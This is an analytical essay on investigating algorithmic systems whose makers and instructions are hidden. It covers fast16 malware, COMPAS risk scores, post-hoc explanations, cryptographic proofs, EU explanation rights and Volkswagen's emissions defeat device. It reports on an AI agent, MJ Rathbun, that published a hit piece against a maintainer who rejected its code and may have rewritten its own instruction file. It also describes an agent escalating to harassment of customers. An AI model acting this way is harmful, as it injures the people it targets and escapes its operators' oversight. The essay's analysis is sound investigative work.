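# Auditing and explaining algorithmic systems whose origin and instructions are hidden

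## What can be hidden and what an investigator can see

In an audit of an algorithmic system, outsiders or people acting for its makers systematically test what the system does or what goals it pursues. The auditor may know whose system it is and be able to question the company. The work is harder when the auditor has a program, a trained model or the traces of an automated agent but does not know who set it running, on what instructions, or why.

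A clear example is svcmgmt.exe, a Windows program compiled in 2005. More than a decade later, someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and almost none of them flagged it. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026), the first public analysis, reports that the program copies itself between machines on a network and installs a driver, fast16.sys, which runs inside the operating system. The driver alters certain engineering programs as the computer reads them from disk, so that their calculations come out slightly wrong. The analysts could learn this from the code, but they could not tell what purpose the errors served because they had not identified all the programs the driver targets. They also did not name its maker.

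### Four questions

It helps to separate four questions: what the system does, what someone told it to do, who is behind it, and what that person wanted. An investigator can answer any one of these firmly and still know almost nothing about the next.

In early 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent's account then published a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes what he managed to find out.

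The agent's post, comments and code submissions were all public, so there was little doubt about what it had done. Its instructions came out only when its operator, who stayed anonymous, made contact and published a file of them. The file includes instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to attack anyone. Shambaugh could not verify it, and he acknowledges on The Shamblog that the whole account may be made up. The operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that its operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI all along.

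Several people may be behind one system. The developer built or trained it, the operator deploys and runs it, and the initiator decided that it should run and for what purpose. The initiator may be the developer, the operator or someone behind both. Attribution, which means linking a system or its actions to a source, can therefore stop at a model, an account, an operator or an initiator. Identifying an account does not by itself identify the person behind it.

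Intent here means what the initiator wanted the system to bring about. The system's objective is what its behaviour actually pursues, whether or not anyone wanted that. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the two differ. A company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment. A customer who receives those messages sees harassment but cannot tell whether the operator was careless or malicious.

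### Code, models and agents

How much an investigator can recover depends on what kind of thing the system is.

Ordinary code is a list of instructions that somebody wrote, and it contains all the conditions and their consequences. However, the compiled form that a computer runs is much harder to read than the source code, and there are mathematical limits on what anyone can prove about a program by reading it.

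The developer of a trained model runs a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs are what the developer wants. Nobody writes the model's rules, so someone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and watch its internal activity, but won't find a line in it corresponding to "reject this applicant".

A language model is a trained model that takes in text and produces more text. The operator usually adds a system prompt ahead of the user's text to set out a role, some rules and perhaps some facts. Users normally do not see this prompt, which together with the assigned task makes up most of the model's initial instructions. Two companies can run identical weights under different system prompts and get a polite banking assistant and a rude comedy character. Because the prompt is not part of the weights, an investigator who seizes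 only the weights does not learn what either company told the model.

An agent is a model joined to tools and a control loop. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a loop in which the agent takes in input, adds it to the text the model reads, chooses a next step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result, and repeats. The transcript records the messages, the tool calls and, where the software keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the same input can produce different traces, so an investigator who reruns the agent may see it act differently from the transcript.

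With agents, it can also be hard to tell which instructions were the initial ones. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's instructions in plain text files on the operator's machine. One of these files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and ends with an invitation for the agent to update it as it learns. The operator said they did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added. So even a genuine copy of the file, taken after the event, would show the instructions as they stood when it was copied, and the agent may have written some of them itself.

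### Levels of access

The evidence about one system usually sits in several places, and an investigator seldom gets into all of them.

| What the investigator has | What it can settle | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: a score, a post, the traces of an attack | What the system produced on this occasion | What other inputs would have produced; the instructions; the people |
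| Black-box queries: sending inputs and seeing outputs | How outputs change as inputs change | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tried; the mechanism inside |
| Code or weights (white-box access) | For code, the conditions and their effects; for weights, internal activity and responses to alteration | Who wanted it and why; for a language model, the system prompt |
| The operator's machine | Instruction files, settings, transcripts | Whatever the operator deleted or never wrote down |
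| The vendor's logs, where a company hosts the model | The text of each model call, its time and the account that made it | What the agent did in the outside world; who really controls the account |
| The developer's training records | Training data, methods, internal test results | What a later operator told the system to do |

The literature on auditing already covers the upper half of the table. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model. It argues that auditors need at least that much, because it yields evidence about the particular system under audit and lets them choose new inputs instead of relying on old records. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That seems too strong, because it holds only if the system treats an auditor's inputs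 the same as everyone else's, and a developer who expects an audit can make the system treat them differently.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With the weights, an auditor can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to see what surfaces. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, code and internal test results, which helps them decide where to look. Finally, they ask auditors to disclose which kind of access they had. This matters when a system's origin and instructions are hidden, because finding nothing after a week of typing questions is weaker evidence than finding nothing after a month with the weights.

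A newer scheme, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), classifies access along three dimensions (the model itself, information about it, and time). It matches its access levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The levels are based on public information about what companies currently allow, so they may differ from actual practice.

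All three works assume a company that can grant access. With a captured program or an anonymous agent, there is nobody to ask, so the table includes rows for the operator's machine and the vendor's logs. An investigator can reach these through seizure, legal process or a vendor's cooperation. They matter a good deal for agents because the victim sees the harm, but the vendor holds the account.

The rows cannot be ranked on a single scale. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. That is a fair measure of access for learning what a system does. But being able to rebuild the system would not help the auditor learn who wanted it in the first place, and a single line in a vendor's log might help more with that.

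### Why code does not fix intent

Suppose an investigator obtains the full source code of a lender's loan software and finds a rule that rejects any applicant whose postcode is on a certain list. The rule has no comment beside it, and there is no record of who added it.

It is clear what the rule does but not why it is there, because people could have written the same line of code for different reasons. Someone may have wanted to keep out an ethnic group that lives in those areas, or may have been pricing flood risk crudely. Or a programmer may have needed a few rejections to test the software and forgotten to remove the list.

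An investigator can calculate this with Bayes' rule. They start with the odds they gave the bad purpose over an innocent one before seeing the new evidence (the prior odds). They then estimate how many times more likely that evidence would be under the bad purpose than under an innocent one, and multiply the prior odds by that ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose that before reading the code, an investigator puts the probability of a bad purpose at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the rule in the code is equally likely under a bad and an innocent purpose, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 10% and the investigator learns nothing about intent from reading every line.

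Now suppose the investigator finds a memo in which a manager asks for a way to keep "those neighbourhoods" off the books, and that such a memo is 20 times more likely under the bad purpose. The odds of the bad purpose rise from 1:9 to 20:9, which is a probability of 20/29, or about 69%. For example, of 1,000 lenders with this rule, 100 have the bad purpose and 900 do not. If such a memo exists at 40 of the 100 and at 18 of the 900, then 40 of the 58 lenders with a memo have the bad purpose.

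The result of this calculation depends heavily on the prior, which the code does not supply. The same memo raises a prior of 1% to only about 17%, but a prior of 50% to about 95%. The "equally likely" assumption also applied only to the rule taken by itself, and the postcodes on the list are evidence too. If they follow the edge of a flood plain, and that pattern is ten times likelier under the innocent purposes, the original 10% falls to about 1%. The investigator needs a flood map to see that pattern.

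An investigator can measure a rule's effects without knowing its purpose. For example, a list of areas drawn up for flood pricing can still burden one ethnic group the most, and anyone who has the list can measure this by comparing it with census figures.

The same reasoning applies to MJ Rathbun. GitHub's activity data show that the account worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. A person typing by hand is very unlikely to have produced that pattern, so it is strong evidence against a human posing as an AI. It is much weaker evidence on whether the agent acted alone or its operator ordered the attack, because one short message from the operator could have left the same public record. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh concedes that someone could have steered the agent part of the time,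 though clearly not all of it.

The operator's denial is even weaker evidence, since an operator who had ordered the attack would probably have published one too. Shambaugh also counts in the operator's favour the match between the instruction file they released and a version on the agent's blog. This looks like double counting, because the operator had shown that they could post to that blog, so a forger could have produced a match as easily as an honest person.

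### When code does shift the odds

Some code is hard to explain as innocent. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company headquartered in Ohio, wrote a function named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's directory of user accounts. If the company disabled his account, the code locked out every other user. The lockout began on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of people. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* reports that a jury convicted him and that he received a four-year prison sentence in August 2025.

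This branch differs from the postcode rule in how it pairs a condition with a consequence. Companies have ordinary reasons to check whether an employee's account is active, and occasionally a reason to lock everyone out, but it is very hard to think of an honest reason to make the lockout depend on that check. If such a branch is a thousand times more likely under sabotage than under any innocent explanation, the prior of 10% rises above 99%. The case also rested on Lu's search history, which showed that he had looked up how to hide processes and delete files quickly. The department cites this as a sign that he meant to obstruct colleagues who were trying to repair the damage.

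Fast16 also contained a condition of this kind, though recognising it took specialist knowledge. In May 2026 Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the driver targets LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The driver tampers only with simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material passes a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium, whose normal density is about 19, reaches 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion device. That threshold would be useless for spoiling car-crash tests or bridge designs. Symantec concludes that the aim was almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. SentinelLABS had examined the same driver a month earlier but could not determine its purpose.

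The code does not answer the remaining questions. Symantec leaves open whether the false results were supposed to look like failure, success or nonsense. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright names Iran as the likely target, but he bases this on the timing and the access the makers needed as well as the focus on uranium, and he does not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The most suggestive clue to who wrote the program comes from outside it. A leaked list of drivers that operators at the US National Security Agency were to leave alone on machines they had broken into includes fast16, with the remark "Nothing to see here – carry on". Someone at the agency evidently knew of the driver, but the agency would have had reason to list an ally's tool as well as its own, so the entry does little to show whose it was.

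## COMPAS: explaining a score whose formula is secret

Unlike the analysts of fast16, who had the whole program, many American defendants have had only a few scores and a company's statement that the formula behind them is a trade secret. The scores come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that predicts whether a person will commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it, and courts, jails and probation departments use it. Outsiders know who is behind COMPAS and what the agencies want from it, but they don't know the rule that turns a person's record and answers into a number.

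The inputs come from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The full questionnaire has 137 items, including one about how hard the person finds it to get a job paying more than the minimum wage. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items do not affect the risk score because they serve a separate assessment of what help the person needs. The software computes a raw risk score, compares it with the scores of a reference population and reports a whole number from 1 to 10.

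### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in prison.

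Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula he was not allowed to see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had the same report as the judge, with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record (12 previous arrests, for example), and could have disputed any of the answers. A defendant could catch a wrong input this way but not a wrong weight, because Northpointe does not disclose the weights.

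The court did limit how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

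The secrecy also affected the court's reasoning. Loomis objected to COMPAS's use of gender, contending that the formula treats it as a risk factor. The state said that the tool assesses men and women identically and then compares each person with others of the same gender. Neither side could prove its version. The Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of gender on the ground that it makes the predictions more accurate, but did not establish how COMPAS uses it.

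### ProPublica's outcome audit

An outcome audit tests a score without using its formula, by checking what later happens to the people who received it. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published one in May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending. The final comparison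 covered 7,214 people of all races.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe disputed the charge by appealing to a different definition of fairness. As the third row shows, a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race.

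Both sides were reading the same data correctly, but it is arithmetically hard for a score to satisfy both. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 future reoffenders in one and 400 in the other. Suppose a score flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 350 reoffenders, so it must flag about 583 people in all. The other 233 are false alarms among the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 47%. In the second group the same calculation gives 187 false alarms among 600 people, or 31%. In Broward County, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended by ProPublica's count, so a score whose flags were equally reliable for both groups was likely to have a higher false-positive rate among the black defendants.

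Critics also attacked ProPublica's statistics. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the US courts' website, concludes that ProPublica's analysis was faulty and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This left too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The error distorts the third row of the table but barely affects the first, ProPublica's best-known result, because a false-positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. That result still depends on treating arrest as a measure of crime, and if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the count of black reoffenders is too high.

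ProPublica also fitted a statistical model to 6,172 defendants and reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after allowing for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending. This is close to a claim about the formula, because it concerns how COMPAS scores two people who are otherwise alike.

### Reconstructing the formula from its scores

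Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which prints an equation for the violent-crime score. The score is a weighted sum of the person's age, their age at first arrest, and three subscales (history of violence, education and work, and past non-compliance), with undisclosed weights. The two ages have minus signs, so a higher value of either lowers the score, and the subscales can only raise it.

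This gave the researchers a way to isolate the effect of age. Among defendants aged 30, the lowest possible raw score belongs to someone first arrested at 30 with nothing against them on any subscale. The scores of two such people of different ages can differ only because of age. If the data include someone like this at most ages, plotting the lowest score at each age will show how the formula treats age. The guide's equation implies that these points will form a straight line.

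The violent-crime score falls by about 0.205 points a year until about age 22, then by 0.070 a year until the mid-thirties, by 0.040 until about 48, and by 0.026 after that. A year of age therefore counts for nearly eight times as much at 20 as at 60. The method assumes that the formula adds its parts together and that the data include people with the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check the second assumption for most of the criminal-history items, but they had none of the 12 answers on education and work.

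The bend matters for ProPublica's statistical model, which sorted people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The model treated a 19-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age, but on the reconstructed curve their violent-crime scores differ by 0.7 points from age alone. Race and age are correlated in these data, so if the black defendants in the youngest group were younger on average than the white ones, the model would have attributed an effect of age to race.

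Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tested whether race helped predict what was left. It helped very little. With their most accurate method, adding race lowered the typical error on the general score from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, and that ProPublica's claim about the formula was wrong.

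The first half of that seems too confident, because a small fall in the typical error is compatible with a steady gap between groups. With two groups of equal size, a constant difference of about a quarter of a point could produce the fall from 0.521 to 0.506. For a defendant under 33, a quarter of a point on the reconstructed curve for the general score corresponds to more than four years of age. The missing answers on work and education might explain such a gap. So although ProPublica did not show that the formula penalises black defendants, the reconstruction doesn't really establish that the formula treats them the same as other defendants.

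None of this changes the false-positive rates in the table, which don't depend on how anyone models age. Rudin and colleagues found that a score based on age alone would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

They had less success finding the effect of criminal history. After they removed the age curve, a person's record predicted surprisingly little of the score. They also found people whose scores looked plainly wrong, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges, among them robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible score for violence. Someone with only the scores cannot tell whether a clerk mistyped something, the software miscalculated, or the formula really works that way.

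Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that Northpointe responded by calling the printed equation "clearly informal" and saying that a guide for practitioners was no place to discuss how the company transforms its variables. This comes close to admitting that the formula is nonlinear. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link to criminal history, so part of the formula's apparent oddity came from their choice of data.

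The company added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its logic. Defendants do not have that access, and it may not help judges much. Rudin and colleagues quote the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who observes that the judge in Loomis understood the calculation no better than the defence did.

ProPublica could count the people COMPAS wrongly flagged without knowing how it flagged them, and others could correct the count because ProPublica had published its data. Claims about the formula itself rested on guesses about age curves and missing questionnaire answers that only Northpointe could confirm.

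### Explanations fitted after the fact

General-purpose "post-hoc" methods can explain a model that nobody outside the company can read by fitting an explanation to its outputs. The two best known are LIME, introduced by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in 2016, and SHAP, introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017. In their usual form, both require black-box access, and ProPublica and Rudin's group had only old records. Northpointe could provide that access by letting an auditor enter invented defendants and see their scores.

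LIME explains one person's score using many slightly altered copies of that person's record. The auditor gets a score for each copy and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's slopes are then used as the explanation.

For example, suppose the hidden rule is the reconstructed age curve for violent crime and the defendant is 22. The auditor asks for scores at ages 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, keeping everything else the same, and the age part of the score is −2.29, −2.49, −2.65, −2.72 and −2.79. If the two outer ages get half the weight of the others, the best-fitting line falls by 0.12 points a year. The auditor would report that each extra year lowers this defendant's score by 0.12. That is a fair summary for ages near 22, but the number 0.12 doesn't appear in the rule, which lowers the score by 0.205 a year below the bend and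 0.070 a year above it.

SHAP starts from the difference between a person's score and a reference score and divides it among the inputs. Suppose an invented rule gives these scores:

| | No previous arrests | Three previous arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Aged 22 | 5 | 9 |

The defendant is 22 with three arrests and scores 9. The reference person is 40 with none and scores 2, so there are 7 points to explain. If the auditor changes the reference person's age to 22 first, the score rises from 2 to 5, so age gets 3 points. If the auditor changes the arrests first, changing the age then raises the score from 4 to 9, so age gets 5. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives age 4 points. Arrests get 2 points when they come first and 4 when they come second, an average of 3. The shares always add up to the full difference, here 4 + 3 = 7. In practice, the software averages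 over a sample of reference people, and with many inputs it estimates the shares instead of trying every order.

The rule behind this table adds 3 points for being under 25, 2 for the arrests, and another 2 for the combination. A different rule could add 4 points for being under 25 and 3 for the arrests, with nothing extra for having both. It would give this defendant the same score and the same SHAP explanation, but it would give a 22-year-old with no arrests a score of 6, where the first rule gives 5. An auditor with only the explanation could not tell which rule was in use, and could only guess whether the 22-year-old's score was 5 or 6.

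The explanation also depends on which reference defendant the auditor chooses. If the auditor compares the defendant with a 22-year-old who has no arrests, arrests account for all of the 4-point difference. Both explanations are correct answers to slightly different questions, and a company could pick whichever sounds better.

A developer who expects this kind of probing can also build a model whose explanations are misleading.

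Explanations fitted to old records are weaker still. Rudin and colleagues note that if age is correlated with questionnaire answers missing from the data, a fitted model will use age as a proxy for those answers. It may then predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS uses age.

### Proving that one rule was applied

Cryptography can instead prove that the company followed its rule while keeping the rule secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, sets out this idea for public decisions.

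The first is a commitment. Before scoring anyone, the company runs the file containing its formula and a long random number through a standard function that returns a short string, then publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the formula, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. In practice, the company can't find a second formula that produces the same string, so it can't secretly change the formula later.

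The second part is a zero-knowledge proof. With each score, the company issues a small file, and anyone can run a public program on it to confirm that the committed formula produces that score from the person's answers. The file reveals nothing else about the formula.

The company writes the calculation as a series of additions and multiplications and encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials. A certain equation between these polynomials holds everywhere only if every step was right. The checker tests the equation at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker picks from about 10^75 possible points, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10^69 of passing. The company adds random terms to hide the actual values.

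With such a system, Loomis could have confirmed that he was scored by the same formula as everyone else. The company could also have settled the argument about gender by proving, for instance, that switching the gender entry never changes the raw score. For the person with 40 charges and the lowest violence score, a valid proof would have ruled out a miscalculation, leaving a typing error or the formula itself as the possible explanations.

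A proof takes the inputs as given, so the defendant would still have to check them, and it cannot cover scores issued before the company published its commitment. It also doesn't show whether the rule is good or why anybody chose it, so the lender's list of rejected postcodes from the previous section would pass as long as the lender applied it to every applicant.

The computing power needed for a proof depends on the size of the model. For a language model with 13 billion weights, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could generate a proof of one run in under 15 minutes, and that the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That is slow for a chatbot that has to answer in seconds. But the violent-crime score in COMPAS uses at most 26 questionnaire items and two ages, so computing power would hardly be an obstacle, though the company would still need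 a reason to produce the proof.

### The right to an explanation in European law

European law gives companies such a reason, although it requires an explanation rather than a proof. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

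The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer, CK, whom an Austrian mobile operator turned down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score, said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An Austrian court found this insufficient, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

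A second court then asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert named the data the company used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check that the information was accurate. Disclosing those scores would provide some of the assurance that a zero-knowledge proof gives without disclosure.

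The CJEU required a less technical explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. The formula alone would not suffice, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data about her would have changed the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

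The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. According to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the ruling also found that an Austrian law that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake was contrary to EU law. This procedure improves on Loomis, where the judge saw no more of the formula than the defendant did. It also addresses part of the problem with LIME and SHAP, because an authority that holds the formula can check whether an explanation describes the rule "actually applied" or merely fits CK's result, which CK cannot do herself.

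Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, anyone seriously affected can ask the organisation to explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This applies even where a person makes the final decision, as the judge did in Loomis. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

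The start date of the Article 86 right is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. Amendments adopted that summer, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and a company could argue that no system is high-risk until those rules apply. Until December 2027, a refused applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

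## Volkswagen and Gauss: reading captured code

The people who studied COMPAS had its scores but not its formula. Investigators of Volkswagen's diesel cars and of Gauss, an espionage program found in the Middle East in 2012, had the software itself. They read the engine software closely enough to explain how it cheated emissions tests, but they could not read all of Gauss because its makers had encrypted one part and left the key out of the file.

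### How the engine software recognised a test

Regulators test a new car model's exhaust in a laboratory before the maker may sell it. The car stands on a dynamometer, rollers that let its driven wheels turn while it stays in place, and a driver follows a published speed profile. The main American profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. The test is effectively a black-box audit with inputs known in advance, so a manufacturer can design a car to run clean only on those inputs.

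Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by also measuring three cars on the road. Two of them, both from the Volkswagen group, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, employees then gave the California Air Resources Board a series of false explanations. In August 2015 one employee told the board, against instructions, that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers. About two weeks later, before anyone had published a full analysis of the code, the company admitted to regulators that it had used a "defeat device".

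The most detailed analysis is *How They Did It* (2017), by Contag, Li and colleagues. They examined the software of a Bosch engine control unit, the small computer that manages fuel injection and exhaust treatment. They downloaded recent versions from a Volkswagen portal for repair shops and got older ones from car tuners, who also trade Bosch's internal documentation. They could not be certain the documentation was genuine, so they checked key parts against the code.

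Bosch's documentation calls the test-recognition logic the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. In the version that Contag and colleagues describe most fully, the software sets this condition when the engine starts if the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Nearly every start meets those limits. The engine then runs in its clean mode until the car does something that rules out an official test.

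The main check first appears in software from May 2007. It compares the distance the car has covered with the time since it set off, using an upper and a lower curve for each test profile. Suppose one pair of curves allows between 4 and 6 km after ten minutes. A car on a motorway at 100 km/h has covered nearly 17 km by then and a car in a traffic jam perhaps 2 km, so neither can be following that profile. Once a car goes outside a profile's curves, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the trip. When it has ruled out every profile, it switches the engine to its road mode.

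The number of profiles grew from five in 2007 to seven in 2009 and later to ten. Some versions from December 2014 also exclude three of the ten profiles if the driver turns the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, because a test on rollers requires no steering.

The two modes use different engine settings. One setting controls how much exhaust goes back into the cylinders. Returning more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter.

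Starting in the clean mode makes sense for a maker that wants its car to pass the test, because a car that wrongly switches to road mode in the laboratory may fail. Wrongly staying in the clean mode on the road only increases wear and fuel use somewhat.

### Searching hundreds of versions

Contag and colleagues then wrote CurveDiff, a tool that searches engine software for this logic without running it. All the versions contain a standard routine that looks up a value on a curve. CurveDiff looks for code that calls this routine twice, with the same time but different curves, and then checks whether a third number lies between the results. It extracts the curves and compares them with the published test profiles, converting speeds into distances. It ignores the last 10% of each test because some curves stop matching near the end, when a switch to road mode would probably go unnoticed.

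They ran the tool on 963 software images (complete copies of a control unit's software). It finished on 924, taking less than two minutes on average, and found the test-recognition logic in 406 of those, or 44%. In 333 of the 406, at least one profile was active. In the other 73, someone had filled the curves with values that no drive could match, which turns the check off. The tool also found at least 247 images in which the test condition changes the settings for recirculating exhaust.

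These figures don't measure the share of Volkswagen's cars that cheated, because the researchers used whatever software the portal and the tuners had. They also checked only some of the tool's findings by hand and give no false-positive rate. A false match seems unlikely, though, because a pair of curves would have to enclose almost all of an official test by chance.

CurveDiff looks for curves, so it is much more likely to miss a device that uses a timer instead. The researchers found one by hand in the Fiat 500X, a car with the same Bosch control unit. Its exhaust system has a trap that collects nitrogen oxides and needs regular purging. Bosch's documentation shows two parallel blocks of logic for starting a purge, one labelled "homologation" (official approval of a model) and the other "real driving". The homologation block works only for the first 1,600 seconds after the engine starts.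 The European test of the time lasted about 20 minutes, so a car would finish it well before the cut-off.

The labels are stronger evidence of purpose than the timer. An engineer could have an ordinary reason for purging a trap more often soon after the engine starts, but whoever named the blocks had the approval test in mind. Volkswagen's device had a much less revealing name. Contag and colleagues think the name reflects the device's first use, altering fuel injection, which affects how loud a diesel engine is.

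Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged the device when the paper appeared.

### Who ordered the device and who knew

The code and its documentation were fairly good evidence of who was responsible for the two devices. Bosch held the copyright on the documentation for all the code that Contag and colleagues examined, and they found no sign that car makers wrote any of the code. Car makers adjust the constants, such as the points on a curve. The researchers therefore concluded that Bosch had created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat had enabled them.

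IAV, a Berlin engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen, also helped develop the device, though someone with only the code would probably not have discovered this. In its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, IAV admitted that a Volkswagen employee asked one of its engineers for help with the device in November 2006, and that the engineer wrote up a change to the "acoustic function" on Volkswagen's behalf. Six months later, the time-and-distance check appears in Bosch's software. IAV may have specified the change and Bosch programmed it, which would be consistent with both accounts, but neither source confirms this.

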